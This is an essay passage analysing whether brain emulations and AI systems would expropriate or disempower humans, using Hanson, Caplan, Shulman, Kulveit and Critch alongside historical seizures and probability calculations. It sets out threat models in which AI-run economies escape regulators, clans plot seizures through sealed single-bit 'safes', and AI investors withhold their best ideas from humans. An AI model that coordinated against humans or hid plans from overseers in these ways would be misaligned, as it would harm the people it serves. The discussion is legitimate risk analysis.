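Caplan doesn't defend the number 100. He may have had human generations in mind, since he writes that ems experience millennia in one human year, and three millennia would hold 100 generations of 30 years. A calendar year contains only 1,000 subjective years, however, so each of his generations would last just ten. Hanson expects em careers to be much longer. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that an em could fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy. If a new generation takes over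 once a century, there are ten in a calendar year:

chance of seizure in a year = 1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 5%

Other assumptions give anything from 1% to near certainty:

| Chance of seizure per generation | 10 generations a year | 40 generations a year | 100 generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

(Forty generations a year would make each one 25 subjective years long, much like a human generation.)

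The fall from 39% to 5% depends on assuming a 0.5% chance per generation, whatever the generation's length. Stretching the generation from ten years to a hundred therefore cuts the chance per subjective year to a tenth. That would be reasonable if the danger arose mainly when young ems took over from old ones who were fond of humans. But a recession, a coup or a close election can come at any point in a career. If the danger comes from events like these, the chance per subjective year should be held constant instead, and 0.05% per subjective year gives 39% per calendar year however long careers last.

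Nobody can measure this risk for ems, but economists have measured something like it for a vulnerable human minority. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama studied 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. The chance of a persecution in a given city was about 2% in any five years. In VoxEU, they give about 2.5% for expulsions in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Anderson and colleagues compound the 2% as Caplan does and get an 82% chance of fifty years without a persecution, and a chance of under 2% for a thousand years.

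The risk in those cities was roughly 4% a decade, about eight times the 0.5% Caplan assumed for each of his ten-year generations. But the 4% is the risk in a single city, and a family that fled one city might still have money in another, whereas Caplan's figure is the chance that humans lose their property everywhere. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few big city-states, so humans could get some of the same protection by spreading their investments among them, unless a seizure in one city set off seizures in the rest.

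### Whether each generation is a new gamble

Caplan's formula assumes that each generation chooses independently of the last, but em institutions might persist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ems set up weak courts, under which each generation has a 5% chance of robbing humans, and a 90% chance that they set up sound courts, under which no generation does. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is about 10% instead of 39%. The long-run risk then depends almost entirely on which kind of courts ems set up at the start, and each month without a robbery gives humans more reason to think the courts are sound.

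Ems could also preserve attitudes in a way that humans can't. Hanson expects them to save archive copies of themselves often and cheaply. In the eleventh month of the era, a clan could restart a copy of a judge saved in the first month, and she would remember her human parents as if she had seen them last week. Her knowledge of the law would be more than 800 subjective years out of date, so she might be more useful to the clan as an envoy to humans than as a judge. Hanson adds that the working population would be old by human standards, which suggests less war, but also poor, which suggests more.

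The risk can also cluster in hard times or grow. European cities were more likely to persecute Jews after cold growing seasons. A drop of one standard deviation in temperature over five years raised the chance by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and the effect was strongest in weak states. Ems wouldn't depend on harvests, but they could have depressions, and one lasting 20 subjective years would take about a week. Caplan himself expects the danger to increase over time. If the risk started at 0.5% per generation and rose by half a percentage point with each one, the chance over a year of ten generations would be 24%, compared with 5% if the risk stayed constant.

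### Rich, idle and outnumbered

Caplan, writing in Econlib, expects the danger to increase because, within a few em generations, ems would develop a separate identity and social network. He regards these as preconditions for ugly and possibly genocidal conflict. Ems would also vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and do none of the work.

Humans and ems would have sharply different living standards. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) imagines humans as "a sort of doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who spend enough on one cheeseburger to keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. If investments doubled every month, an investor who started with $100,000 and spent 1% of the balance each month would be spending about $3.6 million a month after a year. At $0.50 an hour per em, that would keep 10,000 ems running at human speed.

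Humans' idleness may endanger them as much as their wealth. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions*, studied attacks on Jews during the Black Death. Their model predicts that disasters make a majority more likely to persecute a minority, but that the chance may fall again in the worst disasters if the majority needs the minority's economic role. Humans living on dividends would lack that protection, because ems could cancel their shares and still have the factories.

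In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Caplan had taken him to be offering more reassurance than he could. His book calls the comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope", which he said is very different from telling people not to worry. He can offer few guarantees about the em era, and little at all about what follows it.

Caplan replied in Econlib that guarantees were irrelevant. His own argument implied that ems would probably wipe out humans within a year of the era's start, and he asked whether it was wrong, and why. His numbers actually put the chance at 39% after one year, which is too low to call probable. It passes one half after 139 generations, or nearly 17 months, and reaches 63% after two years. Hanson could also have objected that a generation is ten times as long as Caplan's calculation requires. But that would only have shifted the dispute to whether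 the risk applies per generation or per year, and Hanson has no figure for either.

Caplan's calculation assumes ems as human as the ones Hanson describes. He doesn't himself expect any of this to happen, because he thinks employers would copy humble workaholics too docile to pose a serious threat. But docility protects humans only against a revolt from below. If the people or ems in charge ordered a seizure, docile police would carry it out.

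### Clans whose members accept deletion

Hanson relies on the fear of being robbed next, but that fear requires many rival groups. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour self-sacrificing superorganisms, which could become very large and very united.

Part of their advantage comes from how concentration varies during the day. A clan could save an em at its sharpest moment, start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would work while tired or bored, or need to sleep. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. It also means deleting enormous numbers of copies, and an em that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

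A clan like this could also experiment on itself. It could teach a million copies by different methods, use the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the clan would lose little by deleting the failures and could keep the few improvements.

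In a Malthusian economy, even a small advantage could displace everyone else. Suppose the em who earns $0.57 an hour and pays $0.50 for hardware has a self-sacrificing rival that does 20% more work per hour. At the same rate for the work, the rival earns about $0.68. It can offer $0.60 for the hardware and still cover its other $0.07 in costs, but at that price the first em can no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

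Copies who all wanted their clan to profit could also manage without courts in matters where other ems need them. For example, a clan that has bred a better worker has to limit the number of copies to recover the cost of its research. Ordinary ems would need something like copyright to enforce that limit, because the temptation to pirate such a worker would be huge. Copies who all wanted the clan to profit would choose not to pirate the worker, since doing so would reduce the clan's income.

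To keep its copies loyal, the clan would exhaustively test one saved version in staged situations and inspect its software. It would replace each working copy with a fresh copy of that version before experience could change its values. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of the same loyal em, up to one for every other resident. Two groups that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty through joint teams of inspectors. The inspectors would send only short public messages and regularly revert to their saved states, so they would carry no secrets home. Shulman suggests groups could combine in this way until they formed a single world power. Hanson's argument from precedent would not apply to such a power, because it would have no rivals.

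Such a power might instead protect humans better than any ordinary government could. Shulman points out that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Police who never changed their minds could uphold human land titles for a thousand subjective years if the ems who founded the force wanted them to. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first ems carefully, hoping that their successors will stay benevolent.

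### Accepting 90% losses

Shulman also asks how such groups would behave in war. Suppose one power can completely destroy another with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. People who care about their own lives would see this as a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might regard it as no worse than the deletion and replacement it practises every day, because it could fill new hardware with copies of the survivors. If its population doubled every month, it would return to its original size in about 100 days.

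The example leaves out neutral powers. A third power that started at the same size would also double every month while the winner recovered, so it would remain ten times as large as the winner. Loot might narrow the gap, but there would be little of it if the first strike destroyed the enemy completely. A group whose members don't mind dying therefore still has good reason to mind losing 90% of its hardware. Hanson similarly writes that ems need not fear death but would fear war's destruction.

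The threat of property damage could deter a superorganism from attacking humans even if the threat of death to its members could not. But humans might be unable to do much damage. Ems who would risk a 90% loss by attacking each other might risk almost nothing by attacking people who live far from the cities and think a thousand times more slowly.

### Contracts instead of shared values

Hanson replies to the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He observes that evolution and human organisations both achieve strong loyalty at small scales but much less at large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a work team is more united than a nation. He takes this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and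 removing the differences could take a great deal of effort. Shared values also do not guarantee coordination, since people who want the same thing often fail to work together.

Deleting copies before they can drift also keeps them from specializing. An em that spends a year learning one customer's business becomes more useful to that customer, while another copy becomes more useful somewhere else, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that allowed only brief copies of a single version would have a worker who was decent at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Training for fanatical loyalty could also harm other abilities, because evolution has already shaped human minds to fit loyal teams, and pushing them further might make them somewhat less mentally agile.

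Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. Before a copy starts, it can agree to terms under which it receives certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay its way. The copy needs some willingness to accept the deal peacefully, but this is much less demanding than devotion to a group. Since clans need property rights against one another anyway, applying them within a clan takes little extra effort. He concedes only that em organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones.

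Hanson and Shulman disagree less about deletion than they seem to. In Hanson's baseline scenario, most ems at any moment are short-lived copies made for one task, a practice Hanson expects to cut costs by a factor of two or three. These ems don't need to love their clan to accept deletion. So Shulman is probably right that competition would select for ems who accept deletion, but it is much less certain that such ems would form a group that thinks and acts as one.

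Hanson's reply works well against the idea of a superorganism that spans the world, but ems could rob humans without forming one. In his baseline, a thousand clans earn most wages, and each acts as a unit in finance, politics and law. If a trillion ems belonged to a thousand clans, the average clan would have a billion members. Em plotters might therefore need the agreement of only a few hundred clans, whereas short people plotting to kill tall people would have to recruit millions of strangers, any of whom might talk.

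Hanson describes a tool that ems could use to plot a seizure. Two ems can send copies of themselves into a sealed computer, which he calls a safe, to discuss a secret, and the safe lets out only a single bit, such as yes or no. One clan could use it to ask whether another would join in a seizure, and a clan that refused would learn nothing it could report. This doesn't defeat the argument from precedent, because each clan would still have to wonder who would be next. But the case against a seizure would depend more on that argument, because the need to keep a secret among many plotters would no longer make a plot difficult.

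AI systems are already closer to Shulman's picture than ems would be. Companies routinely start a fresh copy of a model for a task and end it afterwards. Merging also seems easier, since a company can collect what many copies did and train the next model on all of it. Caplan's generations would then be successive models. If a company replaced its model every three months, a 0.5% chance per model would come to 2% a year. But that chance could be far higher for AI than for ems, because every copy would share any flaw in the model's training.

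### Three groups of owners

Indigenous peoples in North America lost nearly all their land to a faster-growing population with its own laws. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the historical and present-day lands of most of the tribes within what is now the contiguous United States. Their total land fell by 98.9% if shared land is counted once for each tribe that used it, and by 93.9% if it is counted only once. Of the historical tribes, 42.1% have no federally or state-recognised land today. The rest hold on average 2.6% of their former area.

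Much of this happened through legal documents. The land-cession treaties that Farrell and colleagues used date from 1722 to 1883, a period that typical ems would experience in about 59 days. Tribes later lost 90 million acres, by a common estimate, under a single law, the Dawes Act of 1887. Governments tended to move tribes to land that looked worthless at the time, and the land where tribes live now is hotter and drier on average than the land they lost. The humans in Hanson's scenario also live on land that nobody else wants much. The American record suggests that such land can be a refuge, but that the stronger side decides its location and size.

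Sharing courts and a language with the Crown did not keep England's monasteries from losing their property, though ems who shared both with humans might behave better than settlers who shared neither with the tribes. The monasteries were part of a Church that owned about a third of the land in England and Wales. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, describe how Henry VIII had officials list the Church's income in 1535. Between 1536 and 1540 Parliament passed acts that gave the Crown the property of all 825 monasteries, and the king soon sold most of the land to pay for a war with France.

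English kings had closed priories that belonged to French monasteries, and in 1520 Cardinal Wolsey dissolved about twenty houses to fund an Oxford college and a school, so a careful abbot could have watched the danger grow over a lifetime. Human owners in an em economy would get much less notice, because typical ems would experience five years, the time from Henry's survey to the last of the acts, in less than two days.

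The monks often handed over their buildings peacefully and received pensions. Ems could likewise take human property without wiping humans out, though Caplan moves from one to the other in his exchange with Hanson. Ems who took everything could still feed every human with a tiny fraction of their output. Humans would depend on a payment that ems could stop at any time, and would own no shares or land to support themselves if it stopped.

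The former rulers of the German states did better. A revolution deposed them in 1918, but their property remained in dispute for years, and judges repeatedly ruled in their favour. Communists and Social Democrats then forced a referendum on taking the estates without compensation. Weimarer Republik's *June 1926* records that 14.5 million of the 15.6 million people who voted were in favour. The proposal failed because it needed the support of half of all eligible voters, and only 39.3% took part. A few months later Prussia agreed to a settlement that left its former royal family with about 96,000 hectares and gave the state 63,000.

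The princes' defenders made the same argument from precedent that Hanson does. Conservatives warned that workshops, farms and savings accounts would be seized next, and landowners, industrialists and churches joined the campaign to keep voters at home. Their success shows that fear of a precedent can protect an unpopular group with no power of its own. Their success also depended on a constitution that made expropriation difficult, and in 1939 the Nazi government passed a law that allowed it to reopen the settlements.

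The two European cases differ in who stood to gain. The Communists originally planned to give the princes' land to farmers and tenants, so other large owners had good reason to resist. Henry sold the monasteries' land to people with money, including bailiffs and stewards who had run the estates for the monks. The gentry's share of English land rose from about 25% in 1436 to 45–50% in 1688, while the share of Church and Crown fell from 25–35% to 5–10%. Hanson's argument is therefore most convincing if poor ems want to divide up human wealth and rich clans fear losing their own, and least convincing if the rich clans expect to buy the seized property.

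## How property rights could weaken without a seizure

A government can leave owners with very little without seizing anything. It can tax wealth faster than the wealth grows, let inflation erode the value of savings, buy land from people who don't want to sell, or change who votes on these matters. All of this can be lawful and can happen without anyone planning to harm humans.

### Why states have looked after their citizens

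Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets have served people fairly well partly because they depended on them. People influence a government directly by voting, but they also do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army, and a ruler who wants those things has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

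A government funded by taxes on wages gains when workers become more productive, which gives it a reason to pay for schools. If machines produce most of the revenue, that reason disappears. Soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse to fire on it, but a machine army might not refuse. Human officials interpret the law and use discretion. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law instead, it could become too complex for people to use the courts without a machine's help.

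This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies replace workers with cheaper machines, ministries replace clerks with faster ones, and anyone who holds back loses ground to rivals. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans stay rich but lose their influence. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise argues that AI that replaces labour would give society less incentive to care about humans and would entrench whoever already holds power.

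The best present-day evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. Norway is one exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a state that didn't need its people for anything.

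An em state would still depend on its workers, who would be ems. They would pay taxes and staff the police, and they could refuse orders, so the government would have to keep them content. But ems don't eat, so keeping them content would not require protecting the farmland that feeds humans. If the workers were obedient AI systems instead, a government might need the consent only of whoever controlled them.

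Tax-funded payments would not restore citizens' old relationship with the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state which hands out the wealth produced by AI gains economic leverage over its citizens, who have lost theirs over the state. A woman who dislikes her government can move her shares abroad if she lives on dividends, but if she lives on a public payment, she has to stay where the government pays it.

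*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption while humans still vote, because people losing their livelihoods could elect a government that slows the technology down. Even Beren, who doubts that owning capital would keep humans in control, expects their political power to outlast their economic power and thinks welfare states might share much of the new wealth with them. How long humans keep that political power depends on who else can vote.

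### Votes weighted by speed

*Ideas wanted* is a call for suggestions about democracy among ems and what "one person, one vote" can mean when a person can be copied. If every copy had a vote, a clan could match the votes of 10 billion humans by running 10 billion copies for an hour on election day. At $0.50 per copy, this would cost $5 billion. Running the copies at a hundredth of human speed would cost $50 million.

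Hanson has considered weighting votes by speed, which would stop clans from buying votes with crowds of slow copies. A typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would then have 1,000 votes. Suppose 10 billion humans with one vote each shared an electorate with a trillion typical ems:

human share of the vote = 10^10 / (10^10 + 10^12 × 1,000) ≈ 0.001%

With one vote per head, 10 billion humans among a trillion ems would have about 1% of the vote, which might occasionally decide a close election. If votes were weighted by speed, humans would have about 0.001%, which would almost never decide one. They would also lose their majority very early, since ten million typical ems would have as many votes as all the humans. If the number of ems doubled every month, it would grow from ten million to a trillion in about 17 months.

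If votes were weighted by how fast a mind runs, a mind's voting power would depend on the hardware it runs on, regardless of who owns that hardware. If humans owned a tenth of all computers and rented them out, the ems running on them would cast the votes. Humans could therefore be very rich and have no say in how the government taxed them.

A constitution could give humans their own legislative chamber, with a veto over laws that affect their property. Ems could later abolish the chamber, but they would have to do so openly. This would cause more alarm than an ordinary tax bill, because other minorities might worry about losing their own protections next.

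### Taxes, inflation and compulsory purchase

An em parliament would probably set its taxes in em time. A wealth tax of 1% per subjective year may sound modest, but it is more than investments would earn in that time if they doubled every month. Over the 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, an owner's wealth would be multiplied by

2^12 × 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.18

Without the tax, a human who started with $100,000 and spent nothing would end the year with $410 million. A tax of 0.1% would reduce that to about $150 million, and a tax of 1% would reduce it to about $18,000. An em who had grown up with the tax might see the difference between those rates as a technicality.

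Rich clans would have to pay this tax too, so they would probably fight it. A tax with exemptions would be more dangerous to humans. A parliament might, for example, charge a lower rate to owners who worked in the businesses they owned. The law would not mention humans, but nearly all of them would pay the higher rate.

Inflation would do similar damage to money. Many central banks now aim for 2% inflation a year. If an em central bank aimed for 2% per subjective year, money would lose half its value in 35 subjective years, or about 13 calendar days. Shares and land might keep up with prices, but a fixed pension would be practically worthless long before the end of the calendar year, and so would a bank deposit unless it paid enough interest to compensate.

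Governments can also force an owner to sell land at its market value, as they often do to build roads and railways. An em government might do the same for solar farms and cooling pipes. The owner receives full compensation, so this is not expropriation in the sense used here. But if land prices double every month and the money arrives three months after the valuation, it will buy only an eighth as much land. Prompt payment would solve that problem, but it would not help a family find another farm if the government was buying the whole region.

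### The samurai's stipends

In the 1870s, Japan's government ended the hereditary incomes of the samurai class, mostly by lawful steps. The samurai were hereditary warriors who had ruled the country from 1603 until 1867, and they lived on stipends measured in rice. According to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*, they made up 5–6% of a population of some 30 million. When the government abolished the feudal domains in 1871, the central treasury had to take over all the stipends (Digital Archives, *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*). Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* reports that the stipends then took up between a quarter and a third of government spending.

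In 1873 Japan's government created a conscript army, so it no longer depended on samurai to fight. Late that year it offered samurai with small stipends six years' worth of payments, half in cash and half in bonds, if they chose to give up the stipend. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds, worth about 174 million yen. The order of events fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, since the state stopped supporting its warriors soon after it found other soldiers.

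The terms were much harder on the rich. A samurai with a small stipend could receive bonds worth up to 14 years of it at 7% interest, which paid 98% of his old income each year (14 × 7%). Those with the largest stipends received bonds worth five years' income at 5%, which paid only 25% of their old income. The government's yearly payments fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the exchange.

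But the bonds paid a fixed sum in yen, and the price of rice soon doubled. These prices come from Shindo (1954), in *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era*:

| Year | Price of rice in yen | Rice that a fixed payment bought, compared with 1877 |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 5.16 | 100% |
| 1879 | 8.06 | 64% |
| 1881 | 10.49 | 49% |
| 1883 | 6.08 | 85% |
| 1884 | 5.37 | 96% |

Shindo blames the inflation mainly on about 50 million yen of unbacked paper money, which the government spent on putting down a samurai rebellion in 1877. The rebellion thus helped halve what other samurai could buy with their interest. Prices fell after a new finance minister withdrew much of the paper money.

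Samurai who could wait for the government to redeem their bonds got their money back. According to Basco and Tang, the government had redeemed all the 7% bonds, which made up 62% of the issue, by September 1891. It had paid off the rest by 1906. Some samurai became investors, and in 1879 they and the nobility had supplied 76% of the capital of Japan's new national banks. Many others could not wait or invested badly. An inspector who visited the Ishikawa region in 1882 reported that most former samurai there had no work and faced growing hunger and cold.

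The stipends were payments from the treasury, so they resembled a universal income more than shares or land. The case is therefore a better warning to humans who would live on public money than to those who would live on their own investments. It is also little evidence of how ems would feel, because the reformers were samurai themselves, and some samurai wanted to lose their stipends. Sakeda and Akita describe one, Abei Iwane, who fought his governor for the right to give his up. He argued that anyone who lives on unearned income deprives someone else of a day's labour. An em politician with no human relatives could make the same argument about humans.

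From 1872 the law also let samurai farm, trade or work in industry, and those jobs paid enough to live on. Humans in an em economy would have no such work to turn to. Samurai also had eight years to adjust between the fall of the old regime and the compulsory exchange. Typical ems would experience eight years in three calendar days.

### Shareholders and faster managers

Shares protect against inflation better than bonds do, but shareholders depend on the company's managers. Beren observes that investors have little control over managers even now. Managers know the business better and care about it more than someone who owns a small part of a thousand companies. If the managers were typical ems, they would have nearly three subjective years to act for every day a human shareholder took to respond. Humans could hire fast ems to monitor the managers, but they would then have to trust those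 ems.

Managers could take a lot from shareholders without stealing anything. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has a million shares, each worth $100. If it sells 100,000 new shares at $100, nobody loses, because the company is then worth $110 million. If it instead gives those shares to its managers as a bonus, each share is worth about $91, and the other owners lose 9% of the value of their shares. They gain from the bonus only if the managers respond by adding more than $10 million to the company's value. Where company law lets the board decide, human owners might not learn of the bonus until centuries later in the emulations' subjective time.

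Beren expects human owners to lose some wealth even if every manager is honest. An investor who knew exactly what each AI business would earn could demand nearly all of it in return for capital. In a fast-changing economy nobody knows this, so the founders of the most successful businesses keep part of the gain and reinvest it. Even if newcomers captured only 1% in each round of growth, the original owners' share would keep shrinking. Beren thinks newcomers probably take more than half of the value in practice.

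If human owners lost half their returns while the economy doubled every month, their share of the economy would fall to 3% of its original size after a year, though $100,000 would have grown to about $13 million. Beren accepts that people might live in great abundance even then. The dangers would be rising rents and richer newcomers using their wealth to influence the law.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* reports an argument that everyone would have about equally good AI advisers after the transition, so everyone would earn the same return and today's inequality would become permanent. Trammell adds that AI might be used to make the world more stable, without the shocks that have wiped out fortunes in the past. Humans as a group would then keep their share as long as they saved as much as other owners. *Dos Capital* objects that nobody has explained why humans should keep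 most of the capital in a world where AIs and robots multiply without limit. Equal advice seems a reasonable forecast for two humans who use the same adviser, but less so for a human and an AI system that invests on its own behalf, since the system has no need to reveal its best ideas.

Beren's main historical example is the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without violence. Readers of Beren's essay disagreed about how badly the aristocrats fared. One pointed out that nobles' heirs still have enough money for a life of leisure, and others replied that this describes only the families that survived. Humans who only want somewhere to live could lose their influence and still have enough if they stayed comfortable, but they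 would need to be among the survivors.

### Competition between states

Beren also notes that countries where aristocrats kept control tend to be poor today, because fully industrialised countries overtook them. A state that protected humans might be overtaken in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that insist on human officials, soldiers and regulators to fall behind those that give these jobs to AI.

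How far a state that protects humans falls behind depends on how much protection slows its growth. Suppose two states start out equal, and one doubles its output every month. If protecting humans makes the other grow 10% more slowly, its output doubles 10.8 times in a year instead of 12. Its rival's economy is then 2.3 times as large, and after two years 5.3 times as large. The rival could build a stronger army, or other states could copy the rival's laws. If protection slows growth by only 1%, the rival is 9% larger after a year, a gap that a determined government could probably tolerate.

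As the economy grew, paying humans an income would take an ever smaller share of output, but protecting land would become more expensive. Once machines had filled the deserts, a state that reserved land for farming would have to turn away investors whom its rivals could accept. Competition would therefore put growing pressure on land protection, which is the hardest protection to replace with money.

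Competition also gives states a reason to respect property, even if their rulers care nothing for humans, because investors avoid a government that robs them. In a fast economy, the penalty would come quickly. If capital doubles every month and new investment stops, after three months a state has an eighth of the capital it would otherwise have had.

The threat of capital flight is only as large as the amount of capital that would leave. If humans owned 2% of a state's capital and a new law hurt only them, the state would lose at most that 2%, provided em investors felt safe enough to stay.

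Competition between governments for capital makes an investor's portfolio safer, but it can make the place where the investor lives less safe. Investors can quickly sell shares in one city and buy others elsewhere, but nobody can move a farm, a river or a mild climate. A government that wants to attract capital therefore has good reason to put low taxes on assets that can move and high taxes on those that can't. It can also force the landowners in a valley to sell, then divert the river to cool its computers, and investors who own no land there may welcome the cheaper cooling. Governments face similar pressure to loosen pollution rules, because a company can build its next factory wherever the limits are loosest.

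The owner could move instead, but in the three months a family might need to sell its house and settle abroad, em legislators would have 250 subjective years to change the terms. The family would also need a country willing to admit it. A small state that was a poor site for an em city might try to attract rich humans, as tax havens do now, if stronger neighbours left it alone. It would have little reason to admit people who brought no money.

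## Whether emulations or AI systems would care about a living planet

A government that loosens its pollution rules to attract factories is worse off if its own workers have to breathe the air, because sick workers produce less and may vote it out. Ems don't breathe, and their employers might only have to buy a few extra filters, so a state that depended on ems would have much less reason to clean up the air. Humans would then have to hope that ems or AI systems wanted a living planet for some other reason.

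### What a body needs and what a computer needs

Biological humans need food, water, breathable air, and gravity and air pressure close to what they are used to. Emulated people could do without nearly all of this, according to Michael Ulrich, in *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, an article for the brain emulation group Carboncopies. They would need electricity, materials for hardware, a way to communicate, and surroundings that neither crush nor melt a computer chip. Adding cooling and firm ground gives roughly this comparison:

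| | A human | An em or AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | food from plants and animals | electricity from any source |
| Air | about 21% oxygen and very little poison | none, though moving air can carry heat away |
| Water | clean fresh water for drinking and crops | any cold liquid for cooling, including seawater |
| Temperature | a narrow range close to today's climate | up to about 80°C inside the chip, though cooler surroundings save money |
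| Ground | fertile soil | firm, dry land for buildings, cables and mines |

The two columns overlap on energy, water, cool surroundings and ground that doesn't flood. Some of this overlap helps humans, since a sea wall that ems paid for to keep their own buildings dry would also protect a human town behind it. But ems and farmers may compete for the same river, and ems can meet several of the shared needs in ways that do nothing for humans, such as cooling their computers with salt water.

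Oxygen, soil and pollinating insects matter only to the humans. Oxygen is even slightly harmful to computers, since it corrodes metal and feeds fires, and some data centres today keep oxygen levels low.

### How industry could use up what only humans need

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story that begins with useful office software. Managers find that the software can do most of their job, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another and with robot manufacturers, until they need nothing from the rest of the economy. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everybody enjoys very cheap goods.

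Regulators lose track of these companies once they stop using human currencies, which leave records of transactions. Lawsuits fail too, because competition law requires harm to consumers, and consumers have more than ever. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. Production continues until the farmland, drinking water or oxygen is gone.

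No company in the story intends to hurt anybody. The story ends the same way in Critch's other versions, where engineers lose their jobs before managers or banks automate instead of being left behind. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Persuading one company to behave better would therefore achieve little if its competitors carried on.

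In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch divides industry into a machine economy, which includes mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, and a human economy, which includes farming, health care, education and environmental stewardship. Machines can sustain themselves on the machine economy alone. Critch puts the chance that humans lose control of an early AGI and die out at about 35%. He gives another 50% to a slower extinction in which people gradually hand the economy to machines and then die from pollution, exhausted resources or war.

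One reader of the 2021 post objected that big companies can stay inefficient for years, and that customers may rebel. Other readers pointed out that shareholders also need air, so software that served a company's owners would start securing food and oxygen as soon as they ran short. Critch answered that each board would let its software act with less and less supervision in order to keep up, while wishing that all the other boards would stop. This explains how companies could drift into danger, but not why governments, which already regulate companies over much smaller risks, would do nothing once the air was failing.

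In the 2024 post, Critch argues instead that some owners would not mind. Critch expects 1% to 10% of humans to accept the replacement of humanity, and to gain power as the machine economy grows. Some would be shortsighted or care only about their own group, while others would think that humanity deserves to be replaced or would regard AI systems as its children. Perfectly obedient AI would not help against such people, since it would do what they asked. Critch bases the estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, feel this way. These conversations are some evidence that the attitude exists, but very little evidence of how much of the economy such people would control.

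### Human memories and virtual forests

In an em economy, the managers of these companies would have personal ties to the living world that AI systems would lack. They would remember eating, and one who had learned to swim in a lake might pay to keep it clean. The first ems would also have parents, children and friends who still needed clean water.

Personal ties would cover very few people, though. If most ems descend from a thousand humans, each with 50 close relatives and friends, ems have personal reasons to protect about 50,000 people, or one human in 160,000. An em could also look after an elderly mother by buying her a sealed, cooled house, which is much cheaper than protecting the climate.

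Hanson expects ems to be less connected to nature than people are today. He thinks they would enjoy visiting it but would prefer virtual nature, which is cheaper to visit and which visitors don't damage. Their speed makes this preference more likely. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, three seconds of birdsong would last 50 minutes. To hear it as a song, the em would have to slow down and fall behind its colleagues. An hour in a virtual wood would take 3.6 seconds of real time, and the birdsong would sound normal to the em.

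Virtual visits would keep many tourists out of real forests. But an em who loves walking in a forest would no longer need the real one once a good enough virtual one existed. Feltrin (2026), in *When images outnumber encounters*, observes that people already encounter a growing share of nature through screens. A screen is a poor substitute for a wood, so people who care about woods still want real ones. Ems, however, would see real and virtual trees through the same kind of simulated eyes and might not notice any difference.

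Biological humans might also neglect the biosphere, the sum of the Earth's living systems, if they could live without it. *Why shouldn't we cut the human-biosphere umbilical cord?* (2021), a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that a civilization that uses technology to live apart from the natural world is likely to endanger the biosphere. If so, remembering a human childhood is not enough to make ems protect the biosphere, since even people with bodies and childhoods may not protect it.

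In *Nature is Doomed*, Hanson argues that if civilization keeps growing competitively, it will use nearly all of nature within ten thousand years at most, and more likely within a few centuries, leaving only farms, pets and economically small parks. He does not count on anyone's love of nature to prevent this. Farms survive in his forecast because somebody still wants what they grow, but in an em economy, the only customers for food would be humans and those buying it for them.

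An em who loved wild places might not side with humans, because humans need cropland and the em could reasonably want that land returned to forest. Critch lists anger at what people have done to the environment among the motives for accepting human extinction. Humans need ems or AI systems to value a planet with people on it, which is more specific than valuing a living planet.

### How humans treat other apes

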